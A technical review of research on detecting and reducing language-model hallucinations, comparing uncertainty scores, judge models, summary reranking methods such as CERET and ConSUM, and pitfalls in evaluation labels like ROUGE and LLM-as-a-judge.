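Estimates of how often models repeat errors differ widely, mainly because researchers count different things. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) counts an error only if ten runs gave identical outputs. *From Tokens to Semantics* counts an error if all the sampled responses were grouped as having the same meaning. *HACK* (2025) looks at errors that a model makes despite having the knowledge to answer correctly, and counts those made with high certainty. *The Alignment Paradox*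 (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts errors with an average token probability of at least 0.95.

| Study | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning* | Ten identical outputs from Llama-3-8B on SQuAD | About 12% of hallucinations |
| *From Tokens to Semantics* | All responses in one meaning group | 39–99% of hallucinations, depending on the dataset |
| *HACK* | High certainty | 9–43% of hallucinations made despite having the knowledge |
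| Huang and colleagues | Token probability of at least 0.95 in five instruction-tuned models | 5–16% of errors (calculated) |

The figure of 99% probably overstates the problem, because *From Tokens to Semantics* groups responses by embedding similarity, which often misses changed names and numbers. When GPT-5.4 read amounts from handwritten cheques in one of the paper's tasks, semantic entropy had an AUROC of exactly 0.50, while a method that uses the degree of similarity without forming groups reached 0.77. The responses to the same cheque must therefore have differed in useful ways that the grouping hid.

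Token probabilities reveal some errors that agreement between responses misses. The same paper's TopK score combines the average uncertainty over tokens with how much confidence varies between responses. With GPT-5.4, it beat standard semantic entropy on all seven datasets, by 0.26 on SQuAD but by less than 0.01 on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions. But among hallucinations where all responses fell into one meaning group, 21% to 56% still looked more certain than the typical correct answer.

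In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) first tested whether a model knew the correct answer, and found that it could still give a wrong one with high certainty. High certainty therefore doesn't show that a model is using what it knows.

### Instruction tuning and overconfidence

The training that turns a language model into an assistant seems to make confident errors more common. Huang and colleagues compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. Each base model made between 38 and 104 errors with a token probability of at least 0.95, while each instruction-tuned version made between 560 and 2,061, an increase of 10 to 35 times.

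These multiples are large partly because the base models made so few confident errors. Tuning also increased the number of confident correct answers. Among answers scoring above 0.95, the share that were wrong rose from about 3–4% in the base models to 11–26% in the tuned ones. This share is more useful than the multiples to someone who accepts only answers above 0.95.

The chat format accounts for only part of the change. Huang and colleagues found that three tuned models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models when both were given the same plain prompts without chat formatting. In the one model family they followed through its training stages, training on example answers narrowed the range of likely tokens, and later training on preferred and rejected answers widened the gap between the most likely token and the alternatives.

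They drew ten more samples for each confident error at a temperature of 0.7, and for 68.4% of the errors, every sample repeated the same false name. They also report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for base models but only 0.51 for tuned ones. The 0.51 may apply only to confident answers, since it is hard to reconcile with other results for tuned models. In Chauhan's study, for example, a closely related score reached 0.79 for the tuned Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA.

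### Questions without an answer

The SelfAware results are the worst in Chauhan's study. All the questions are unanswerable, so the right response is to admit uncertainty, but the models did this only 7–12% of the time. For GPT-4o, 13 of the 15 scores had an AUROC below 0.5, and P(True) was the lowest at 0.33. Combining scores didn't help, since no combination had an AUROC above 0.61 for any model.

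Chauhan calls this a universal blind spot, in which models confidently invent the same answer every time. The evidence for repetition is weak for two of the three models, GPT-4o and Gemini. Their agreement was measured by exact matching, which gave a score of zero for every question, and the sorting rule then counted all the samples as agreeing. The 71–72% of answers labelled entrenched therefore reflect token confidence alone. For Llama, whose agreement score varied, 62% of the answers were labelled entrenched and 27% drift.

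The grading counts a response as correct only if it contains a phrase such as "I don't know" or "no definitive answer", so a sensible reply that is worded differently can count as a fabrication. The scores are also used for an unusual task, ranking a few refusals above many answers. A model might well rate "I don't know" as a false answer to the question, which could explain why P(True) does worse than guessing.

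The models answered when they should have refused, which is still a problem. Kalai and colleagues argue that training and testing both encourage this, because most benchmarks give credit for a lucky guess and none for admitting uncertainty. CERET's hit rate has the same flaw, since "I don't know" scores zero, just like the wrong answer "Russell". Kalai and colleagues propose changing how the main benchmarks score expressions of uncertainty.

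### Evidence from outside the model

Prompting the same model differently or sampling it again does little to reduce confident errors. Huang and colleagues tested five methods that need no retraining, including cautious prompts, self-correction and voting over samples. When set to keep at least 97% of the correct answers, the methods removed at most about 8% of the confident errors.

A different model is more useful because it tends to make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. Suppose a model gives unanimous answers to 100 questions, 80 of them right and 20 wrong. If a second model agrees with 75% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, accepting only shared answers leaves 60 right and 2 wrong. The error rate falls from 20% to about 3%, but the program withholds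 20 right answers.

Tan and colleagues used less computation by having the second model process the first model's answer rather than generate its own. A probe then predicts from the second model's hidden states whether the answer is correct. Adding this probe to the first model's probe raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75 to 0.83, with both probes trained on the other question set. Even a second model with 3 billion parameters helped a 7-billion-parameter model, but larger ones helped more. The method needs labelled answers and access to hidden states, which rules out most commercial models.

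A judge model needs only the question and the answer. In Chauhan's study, each model rated its own answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated them too. On the answerable questions, Sonnet had the higher AUROC in eight of nine comparisons, and in five of these the difference was between 0.07 and 0.19. Sonnet may know more than the models it judged, but that can't explain why the best judge of GPT-4o's answers on PopQA was the much smaller Llama-3-8B, with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.64 for GPT-4o judging itself.

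Even so, no judge scored above 0.65 on GPT-4o's TriviaQA answers. Judges are trained on much of the same web text as the models they rate, so they can share the same misconceptions. They also have no way to determine the answer to an unanswerable question.

Retrieval avoids this dependence on what models remember. A reliable account of the 1707 shipwreck would support Shovell and contradict Russell, however many samples named Russell. Chauhan recommends sending questions outside a model's knowledge to a search, or refusing them, before computing any score. This requires a way to recognise such questions, and the study does not test one. Its closest test was a probe on Llama's hidden states, which separated refusals from fabrications with an AUROC of at most 0.63. For factual questions, it might be safer to search by default than to search only when a score indicates doubt.

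Changing how models are trained could reduce confident errors. Standard preference training keeps rewarding a wider gap between the preferred and the rejected answer. Huang and colleagues limit that gap according to how uncertain the model is. In tests with Mistral-7B, this produced up to 35.3% fewer confident errors than standard preference training (850 fewer), but about 1,560 remained. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning* instead trains models to vary their answers when they are uncertain, so that agreement scores can detect the uncertainty. The variation has to be limited to uncertain cases, or the scores will start to flag correct answers.

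## Which scores help on summarisation

Disagreement between outputs is weaker evidence of error in summaries than in short answers. Two correct answers to the admiral question must name the same man, but two correct summaries of an article can have little in common. For example, one summary of a report on a new vaccine might give its approval date and another its trial results, and neither would entail the other. A program can check each statement in a summary against the source document, but CERET does not use the source.

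### The same scores on answers and summaries

Li and colleagues tested their detectors on summaries as well as questions. The articles came from XSum, a set of BBC news stories with one-sentence reference summaries. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the same four models.

| Score | Questions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Perplexity | 0.70 | 0.58 |
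| Semantic entropy probe | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| P(True) | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| NLI check against other samples | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on correctness | 0.78 | 0.63 |

Every score did worse on summaries. The NLI check's performance dropped the least, perhaps because it tests for support or contradiction in the other samples and doesn't require whole summaries to match. It did as well as the trained probe, but its AUROC of 0.63 is still low.

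The lowest figures may be no better than guessing. None of the roughly 500 averages in the benchmark's main table is below 0.50, although many are just above it. An uninformative score should fall below 0.50 about half the time, so the benchmark may have reversed the direction of any score that fell below it.

### CERET on dialogues

Cai and colleagues tested CERET on TodSum and DialogSum with the same two 2023 models they used for question answering. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores, and its last row is CERET's gain divided by the oracle's gain.

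| Selection rule | Vicuna, TodSum | Vicuna, DialogSum | Llama 2, TodSum | Llama 2, DialogSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refinement | 38.8 | 32.7 | 40.1 | 30.3 |
| The model picks a candidate | 39.1 | 32.7 | 40.5 | 30.4 |
| CERET | 40.7 | 34.0 | 41.4 | 30.8 |
| Oracle | 45.7 | 41.7 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| Share of the possible gain | 28% | 14% | 22% | 6% |

CERET came first in all four summarisation tests, but it achieved a smaller share of the possible gain than on question answering, where the range was 21–34%. The 1.6% advantage in the paper's abstract is again the largest of four margins over a rival method, and the others are 1.3, 0.9 and 0.4 points.

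CERET was compared only with the model's own choice, because majority voting doesn't work on open-ended text. Picking the longest candidate would also have been a useful comparison, since CERET's entailment score favours extra detail. On TodSum with Vicuna, ROUGE-1 rose by 1.9 points but ROUGE-L by only 0.1. The chosen summaries therefore shared more words with the reference, but the longest sequence of shared words in the same order was hardly any longer.

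Cai and colleagues also tried each score alone with Vicuna:

| Score | TodSum | DialogSum |
|---|---|---|
| No refinement | 38.78 | 32.67 |
| Stability only | 40.27 | 34.17 |
| Entailment only | 40.67 | 32.30 |
| Cross-input uncertainty only | 39.27 | 32.60 |
| All three, with tuned weights | 40.69 | 34.27 |

The combination beat the best single score by negligible margins, 0.02 points on TodSum and 0.10 on DialogSum. The paper gives two results for the combination on DialogSum, 34.27 here and 34.0 in the main comparison, a difference larger than the gain from combining the scores.

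Entailment was the best single score on TodSum but the worst on DialogSum, where it did worse than no refinement. Reference length may explain this. The TodSum reference for the dialogue about the train and the church has 41 words and lists the departure time, the route and the name of the church. A detailed candidate shares more words with such a reference. DialogSum references average only 21 words, so extra detail is more likely to lower the score.

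Stability was the safer choice, giving 78% of the combination's gain on TodSum and 94% on DialogSum when used alone. The exact weights mattered less than they did on questions. When Cai and colleagues varied them without setting any to zero, ROUGE-1 changed by no more than 0.2 points, and the DialogSum combinations stayed close to the tuned result.

Combining the scores clearly helped only in the small Claude 2 test. On 100 DialogSum conversations, ROUGE-1 was 32.6 without refinement, 34.8 with stability, 35.0 with either entailment or uncertainty, and 36.9 with all three. The pattern was similar for BERTScore, which was 37.1 with all three scores and at most 35.7 with a single score.

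A lead of 1.9 points on 100 conversations is suggestive but uncertain. If we assume that the difference between two rules has a standard deviation of 10 points across conversations, the standard error of the average difference is 1 point. On the full DialogSum test set with Vicuna, the same combination added almost nothing.

### Agreement plus a check against the source

ConSUM, a method from May 2026, combines agreement between summaries with the source check that CERET lacks. Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, describe the following procedure:

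1. Generate 16 candidate summaries of an article.
2. Sample 64 more summaries from the same model, to use only for comparison.
3. Score how well each candidate agrees with the 64 samples.
4. Score how well the article supports each candidate.
5. Convert both scores to z-scores and choose the candidate with the highest weighted sum.

Let $p_e(y,r_j)$ and $p_c(y,r_j)$ be an NLI model's probabilities of entailment and contradiction between candidate $y$ and sample $r_j$. If $F(y,d)$ is the candidate's consistency with document $d$ and $Z$ stands for the z-score, the agreement score $A$ and the final score $S$ are

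$$A(y)=\frac{1}{64}\sum_{j=1}^{64}\bigl[p_e(y,r_j)-p_c(y,r_j)\bigr],$$

$$S(y)=w\,Z\bigl(A(y)\bigr)+(1-w)\,Z\bigl(F(y,d)\bigr).$$

The weight $w$ is 1 when only agreement counts and 0 when only the source score counts. The agreement step is also minimum Bayes risk selection, but it uses an NLI metric called MENLI instead of embedding distance. For the source score, Soetedjo and colleagues tried two existing metrics, FENICE and FIZZ. Both split a summary into small facts and use an NLI model to check each one against the article. FENICE usually finds three to six facts, and FIZZ many more.

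The settings listed for MENLI indicate that, like CERET, it tests whether the candidate entails the samples, not the reverse. It should therefore favour longer summaries. Soetedjo and colleagues did find a slight positive correlation with length, which surprised them.

An example with invented scores shows how the weight can decide the result.

| Candidate | Agreement | Source consistency | Final score, *w* = 0.25 | Final score, *w* = 0.75 |
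|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.70 | −0.61 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.31 | −0.92 |

B ranks first with the lower weight and A with the higher one, although A has the weakest support in the source. In a weighted sum, weak support in the source lowers an output's total but does not rule the output out.

Comparing the candidates with a separate random sample seems to work better than comparing them with one another, as CERET does. In preliminary tests, it nearly always did, and the factuality scores rose with the number of samples. But ConSUM needs 80 summaries and 1,024 agreement comparisons per article, while CERET needs five candidates and 20 entailment comparisons.

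### The best weight changes with the dataset

Soetedjo and colleagues tested the weights on XSum and on CNN/DailyMail, a set of news articles whose reference summaries often copy sentences from the article. They rescaled several quality and factuality measures to a common range and averaged them.

| Weight on agreement | FENICE, CNN/DailyMail | FENICE, XSum | FIZZ, CNN/DailyMail | FIZZ, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
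| 0 (source only) | 81.05 | 34.67 | 14.15 | 17.37 |
| 0.25 | 62.29 | 77.83 | 36.88 | 13.23 |
| 0.5 | 72.64 | 75.95 | 49.76 | 26.86 |
| 0.75 | 81.05 | 77.52 | 71.08 | 55.03 |
| 1 (agreement only) | 68.86 | 39.70 | 69.69 | 76.19 |

With FENICE on CNN/DailyMail, the source alone tied with the 0.75 blend, and both intermediate blends did worse. On XSum, the best weight was 0.25 with FENICE and 1 with FIZZ. Soetedjo and colleagues chose 0.75 as a reasonable compromise for both datasets.

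These averages don't show how large the differences are in the original measures. With a weight of 1, the source metric has no influence, so the program should choose the same summaries with FENICE as with FIZZ. Yet on XSum those summaries score 39.70 in one column and 76.19 in the other. The rescaling evidently depends on the other results in the column, so a large gap in the table may reflect a small original difference.

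### Each score wins on measures like itself

The main tests used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and three older models, BART, PEGASUS and T5, which their developers or Soetedjo and colleagues had trained on news summaries. The next table gives FIZZ scores for the chosen summaries, with FENICE as the source score and a blend weight of 0.75. The figures for the older models are averages over the three.

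| Models and dataset | No reranking | Source only | Blend | Agreement only | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, random sampling, CNN/DailyMail | 39.4 | 55.8 | 52.4 | 47.3 | 84.2 |
| Older models, beam search, CNN/DailyMail | 68.4 | 68.9 | 65.9 | 60.6 | 92.7 |
| Llama 3, CNN/DailyMail | 25.0 | 31.1 | 28.5 | 24.7 | 55.7 |
| Older models, random sampling, XSum | 16.9 | 28.8 | 27.8 | 26.2 | 51.1 |
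| Older models, beam search, XSum | 25.1 | 33.2 | 27.5 | 22.9 | 58.2 |
| Llama 3, XSum | 22.1 | 27.4 | 24.4 | 21.4 | 50.8 |

The source score alone beat the blend in all six rows, and the blend beat agreement alone. With beam search on CNN/DailyMail, the blend did worse than no reranking. The paper's conclusion that ConSUM improves factuality in every setting is therefore too strong.

The order reverses under MENLI. On XSum with random sampling, MENLI's average probability that the reference contradicts the summary was 31% without reranking. It fell to 24% with the source alone, 20% with the blend and 18% with agreement alone. The paper's text describes this as a gain in entailment, but its table lists the figures as contradiction scores. Llama 3 and beam search gave the same order on both datasets.

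In both results, the score that does best is the one most similar to the measure used for grading. FIZZ and FENICE work on similar principles, and MENLI supplies the agreement score. Soetedjo and colleagues left out cases where the same metric was used both to choose and to grade the summaries, but they kept these closely related pairs. The oracle column shows how much this can matter. FIZZ needs no human reference, so a program could reach the oracle by using FIZZ to choose summaries. Its FIZZ score would more than double in most rows, but this wouldn't prove that the summaries contained far fewer errors.

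Results were mixed on UniEval, a trained evaluator that neither score uses. For the older models with random sampling on CNN/DailyMail, the summaries chosen by FENICE scored 85.2, those chosen by the blend scored 83.3, and those chosen by agreement alone scored 81.4, the same as with no reranking. For Llama 3 on that dataset, agreement alone narrowly beat FENICE, 92.99 to 92.63. UniEval also measures fluency, coherence and relevance, so its scores don't reflect factuality alone.

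Conflicts between measures are a general problem in this field. *Can We Trust the Performance Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares 14 uncertainty methods on summarisation against 31 quality measures and recommends using several measures that don't correlate with one another.

### What human readers thought of ConSUM

Human ratings avoid some of this circularity. For each of 50 CNN/DailyMail articles, three crowdworkers rated five summaries on a scale of 1 to 5. All the summaries came from BART with beam search, except the human-written references.

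| Summary | Factuality | Informativeness | Average with fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written reference | 4.57 | 3.32 | 3.92 |
| No reranking | 4.79 | 4.19 | 4.56 |
| Agreement only | 4.74 | 4.31 | 4.57 |
| Blend with FIZZ | 4.77 | 3.99 | 4.48 |
| Blend with FENICE | 4.87 | 4.30 | 4.63 |

The FENICE blend had the highest factuality rating, but it scored only 0.08 points above no reranking on a five-point scale. The other two methods scored slightly below no reranking. These small differences don't show a clear reduction in errors, especially as the ratings were already near the top of the scale. The test also didn't include the source-only method, so it can't show whether agreement adds anything to a source check.

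The paper probably overstates how much the raters agreed. For each article, Soetedjo and colleagues took the highest of the three correlations between pairs of raters, and these averaged 0.70 across articles. If three people ranked five summaries at random, this method would give an average of about 0.35, while averaging all three correlations would give about zero.

### Combining sentences from several summaries

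ConSUM has to accept or reject a whole candidate, even if only one of its sentences is wrong. Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, instead build a summary from sentences in several candidates. They give sentence $i$ a utility of

$$u_i=\lambda_{\text{cov}}\,g_i+\lambda_{\text{fact}}\,m_i,$$

where $g_i$ measures its relevance to the source, $m_i$ estimates how well the source supports it, and the two $\lambda$ settings are weights. The program looks for a set of sentences with high utility and little repetition, up to a fixed number, and arranges them in the order of the source. No model rewrites the result, so this step can't add new claims.

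The table compares the method with Llama-3-8B's direct output. The MiniCheck model checks statements against a document. The task in Multi-News is to write one summary of several articles.

| Dataset | MiniCheck, direct | MiniCheck, selected sentences | ROUGE-1, direct | ROUGE-1, selected sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 76.0 | 87.6 | 39.0 | 26.4 |
| Multi-News | 60.5 | 83.2 | 38.8 | 32.2 |

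Measured source support rose sharply while ROUGE-1 fell, so someone choosing a method by ROUGE, as Cai and colleagues did, would have rejected this one. But in 100 blind comparisons on CNN/DailyMail, with outputs from BART and Llama, human readers preferred the selected sentences 61 times and the direct summary 26 times. They also rated the selected version higher for factual consistency (4.47 against 4.03) but slightly lower for coherence.

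Only one person judged each pair, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic gains may partly reflect overlap between the selection and grading metrics. The readers also found the selected summaries more concise, so some of the gain may come from making fewer claims that could be wrong. The method would help little with CERET's TodSum candidates, which are single sentences.

### Where token uncertainty rises

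Token probabilities can help locate where an unsupported statement begins in a summary. Van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022) tested this in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, using 500 XSum reference summaries in which people had marked the unsupported parts. They ran two summarisation models over the references and computed the entropy of each model's next-token distribution before each token.

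For one model, the average entropy was 3.11 at the first token of an unsupported passage, 2.45 at its later tokens and 2.39 at supported tokens. The other model also had its highest entropy at the first token. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which model is which. Once an unsupported passage has started with a wrong name, for example, the rest may be easy to predict.

The first token of an unsupported passage adds only about 0.03 to the average entropy of a 25-token summary, which helps explain why perplexity is weak on summaries. The highest token entropy in each sentence may be more informative than the average.

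van der Poel and colleagues used the rise in entropy to change how the model chooses tokens. When the entropy $H$ reaches a threshold $\tau$, their method penalises tokens that would be likely even without the source. If $x$ is the source and $y_{<t}$ is the summary so far, the score of token $y$ is

$$\log p(y\mid y_{<t},x)-\lambda\,\mathbb{1}[H\ge\tau]\,\log p(y\mid y_{<t}).$$

The second probability comes from a language model that isn't given the source, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an article is about a trial in Cardiff, and the summarisation model gives "London" a probability of 0.30 and "Cardiff" 0.25. The model without the source gives them 0.20 and 0.01. With $\lambda$ at 0.13, close to the value for the weaker model in the study, London scores −0.99 and Cardiff −0.79, so the method picks Cardiff.

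The effect on whole summaries was small and mixed. For BART, one automatic factuality measure rose from 0.126 to 0.128 while another fell from 0.232 to 0.227. For the weaker model, the first measure rose from 0.155 to 0.167 and the second fell from 0.221 to 0.193. High entropy can show where to check a summary, but it doesn't provide the correct fact. In one example, an article reports that a drunk driver killed a police support officer on a motorbike. The weaker model's original summary mentions one death, but its revised summary wrongly says that a couple died.

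### Long documents

Long sources make checking harder, because a program has to find the relevant passage before it can judge a statement. They also force a summary to leave more out, so a useful score has to distinguish omission from invention. In *Preserving What Matters* (2026), models summarised financial documents separately and then in pairs, and a judge model rated the summaries for hallucination, with 10 as the best score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 10.00 to 3.63 when it had to cover a pair in about 100 words, mainly because the judge compared each short summary with a reference of 450 to 600 words and treated missing details as hallucination.

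*LongSumEval* (2026) uses questions and answers to detect omissions and contradictions separately. If a summary doesn't answer an important question about the document, the program prompts the model to add the missing information. If a claim conflicts with the source, the program gives the model the correct fact so it doesn't have to search the whole document again.

*AgenticSum* (2026), which covers clinical notes, scores each sentence against the source in two ways. One score measures how much the model attended to the source while writing the sentence, and the other is a judgment of whether the source entails it. The entailment judgment is the more direct test because a model can attend to a passage and still misstate it.

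*LongNovel* (2026) provides a benchmark for detecting errors in summaries of novels. Three commercial models inserted eight types of error into human-written summaries. Two people then checked 204 test summaries against the books and agreed closely (coefficient 0.90) on which ones contained hallucinations. Inserted errors give clear labels, but they may be easier or harder to detect than the errors a model makes by itself.

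### Which score to use

When unsupported statements are the main concern, the source check should come first. A program can split each candidate into claims, check them against the source and reject any candidate with a claim that clearly fails. It can then choose among the rest by agreement or by how much of the source they cover. Under ConSUM's weighted sum, a candidate that fails the source check can still win if its other scores are high enough. None of these studies tested this two-step rule, so it needs to be tested on the user's own documents. If every candidate fails, the program can select supported sentences from several of them, or withhold the summary.

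A judge model can replace the separate metrics, but its instructions need the same care. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) has a judge choose among three summaries, with weights of 35% for faithfulness, 35% for coverage and 15% each for coherence and concision. If two summaries tie on coherence and concision, one that scores 6 out of 10 for faithfulness and 10 for coverage beats one that scores 9 for faithfulness and 6 for coverage. Requiring a faithfulness score above 6 would prevent this.

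Choosing among existing summaries also seems safer than asking a model to revise one without new evidence. In *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025), self-refinement slightly improved coverage but lowered faithfulness compared with a plain prompt. Reranking improved both, and adding preference training improved them further.

If a source check is too slow or expensive, stability is the best default among CERET's scores. It did well on both dialogue sets, though only as measured by ROUGE. Entailment between candidates suits tasks where readers want detail, if the program limits length. There is too little evidence to use cross-input uncertainty alone, since its only good result comes from the 100 Claude 2 conversations.

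Semantic entropy over whole summaries and stated confidence are poor choices, because both performed close to chance on XSum. If token probabilities are available, a program that can't check every sentence can use peaks in entropy to decide which ones to check first.

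## Checking whether hallucination has fallen

Studies of these methods support three different claims, and only one of them is that hallucination has fallen.

| Claim | What to measure | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The outputs match references better | Word overlap or exact match with reference texts | Whether the text contains fewer false statements |
| A score detects errors | How well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, for example by AUROC | Whether a program that uses the score delivers fewer errors |
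| The delivered text contains fewer errors | False or unsupported statements in the final text, with and without the method | How many answers and true details users lose |

Outputs can become more accurate while matching reference texts less closely, or the reverse. When Wang, Wang and Xu built summaries from well-supported sentences, measured source support rose while ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, fell. Detecting errors doesn't reduce them unless a program acts on the score, and a correction can add new errors. Cai and colleagues measured only how closely CERET's outputs matched reference texts, and most of the evidence for ConSUM comes from automatic metrics.

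### How ROUGE and exact match mislabel answers

As the summaries about the Ebola vaccine showed, a false summary can get a higher ROUGE score than a faithful one.

In question answering, researchers often turn ROUGE-L into a right-or-wrong label with a cutoff, such as 0.3. If the answer has *a* words, the reference has *r* words and the longest shared sequence has *L* words, the score is 2*L*/(*a* + *r*). Suppose the reference is "Sir Cloudesley Shovell":

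- "Sir Francis Drake" shares one word, so it scores 2/6 = 0.33 and counts as right.
- "The admiral who died when four of his ships sank off the Scilly Isles in 1707 was Sir Cloudesley Shovell" has 20 words and shares three, so it scores 6/23 = 0.26 and counts as wrong.

Exact match rejects Drake, but it also rejects the correct sentence and the paraphrase "Admiral Shovell", so a system could raise its hit rate just by giving shorter answers.

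Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, compared several labelling methods with human judgments of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to 100 TriviaQA questions. Exact match was among the worst. ROUGE-L was mediocre with a cutoff of 0.3 but good with 0.1, close to language models used as judges. A low cutoff suits wordy answers like the one about Shovell, but it still accepts Drake, so no single cutoff is safe for every model and prompt.

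### How answer length distorts detection results

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) measures how much these labels affect detection results. The study ran six detectors on answers that Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B gave to three sets of questions, and scored the detectors first against ROUGE-L labels and then against labels from GPT-4o-mini. The table gives average AUROCs for four of the detectors. EigenScore measures how spread out the hidden states of several samples are, and eRank estimates how many dimensions the hidden states effectively use.

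| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE-L labels | Mistral, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Perplexity | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| EigenScore | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| eRank | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The largest drop was for perplexity with Mistral on NQ-Open, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper calls this a 45.9% drop, but that divides by the lower number, and the drop from the starting value is 31%. With Llama, three of the six detectors did slightly better under the judge, so ROUGE doesn't always inflate results. The change in ranking matters more for choosing a method. Semantic entropy ranked first for both models under the judge, but for neither under ROUGE-L.

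Answer length explains much of this. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, and ROUGE-L penalises long answers, so EigenScore and labels based on ROUGE-L can agree for reasons unrelated to truth.

Suppose a model gives 100 right and 100 wrong answers, and half of each group are long. Length doesn't predict correctness, so its AUROC is 0.50. But if ROUGE-L wrongly marks 40 of the 50 long right answers as incorrect, length's AUROC appears to be 0.74.

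Random labelling mistakes are less harmful. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, derive the effect of flipping each label with probability *p*:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}}=(1-2p)\,\text{AUROC}+p.$$

When right and wrong answers are equally common, mislabelling 10% of them at random lowers an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.74 and one of 0.70 to 0.66. Both scores move towards 0.50 but stay in the same order. Labelling mistakes related to answer length can reverse that order.

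Length may also help predict real errors. Janiak and colleagues found that wrong answers tended to be longer even when the judge labelled the answers. When the prompt included five worked examples, the length of a single answer had an average AUROC of 0.67 for Llama and 0.69 for Mistral. The average length of ten samples reached 0.72 and 0.71, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. Averaged over four models and four datasets, answer length did well under word-overlap labels but ranked last under judge labels. How useful length is probably depends on the model and prompt, so it is worth including in every test as an easily computed baseline. A complicated detector isn't worth using if it can't beat a word count on properly labelled answers.

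### Judge models also need checking

Judge models usually agree with people better than ROUGE does, but they still make many mistakes. Janiak and colleagues had three people grade 200 Mistral answers. The graders confirmed 74% of the judge's hallucination labels and 40% of ROUGE's. These figures don't measure general accuracy, because the sample included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed.

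Ilia and Aziz reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in text generation and found that 61 used automatic labels, but only 14 of those checked the labels against human judgments.

In their own experiments, label errors did the most harm to the best scores. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, human labels ranked an agreement score first of seven, with an AUROC of 0.82, and entropy last, with 0.67. The least accurate automatic labels nearly reversed this order, ranking the agreement score about sixth and entropy about first on average.

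A judge's accuracy predicted only roughly how well it would rank the scores. Ilia and Aziz therefore recommend computing the final comparison, such as AUROC, with both human and judge labels on a sample of answers. In their tests, about 100 human labels per model-dataset pair were enough to tell good judges from bad ones.

Researchers can also make a method look better by choosing a favourable label. When Ielanskyi and colleagues ranked 14 uncertainty scores using an average over several judges, perplexity was in the top three in 13% of cases. Picking the most favourable label for perplexity raised this to 44%. They also found that the standard deviation of a result could reach 0.04 with a single judge, and averaging four judges roughly halved it. By comparison, trained combinations of scores beat the best single score by about 0.03 on short answers. Using the same judge for both methods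 cancels some of the noise, but not necessarily all.

General hallucination metrics are unreliable too. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several with human labels on five sets of dialogues and answers. GPT-4 as a judge was the most consistent, with an average F1 of 0.74. Two other metrics appeared to do well on some sets only because they labelled every output a hallucination and most outputs in those sets were hallucinations.

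### Correcting a judge's error rate

If people have checked some of a judge's labels, a standard formula from epidemiology can correct its overall result. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, propose such a correction, with confidence intervals that account for uncertainty in both the test answers and the human-checked ones. Let $p$ be the share of answers the judge accepts, $q_1$ the share of right answers it accepts and $q_0$ the share of wrong answers it rejects. The estimated accuracy is

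$$\hat\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_1+q_0-1}.$$

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. If 70% of a model's answers are right, the judge accepts 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 75.5% of all its answers. The formula gives (0.755 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.65 = 70%, which is the true share of right answers.

The correction can be badly wrong when it is used to compare two systems. Suppose a rewriting step fixes nothing but makes wrong answers more convincing, so the judge now rejects only 50% of them. The judge's acceptance rate rises from 75.5% to 81.5%, although accuracy is still 70%. Correcting with the old values of $q_1$ and $q_0$ gives an accuracy of 79%, so the false gain grows from 6 points to 9.

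Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this problem when comparing two models on biology questions. The correction assumed the judge was equally accurate on both models, and it confidently favoured the wrong one. Fiedler recommends checking the judge on both systems and treating results with caution if $q_1+q_0-1$ is small or differs between them. It is especially likely to differ when a method changes the style of the answers.

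### Detection results by task

In summarisation, the choice of metric can change the conclusion. One of the uncertainty methods that He and colleagues compared in 2024 used the probability of the whole summary. For Llama 2's summaries of emails, its prediction-rejection ratio was 0.21 with ROUGE-L as the quality metric, but −0.13 (worse than random) with SummaC, which checks a summary against its source. On 100 dialogue summaries that people had rated, the uncertainty methods often did no better than random.

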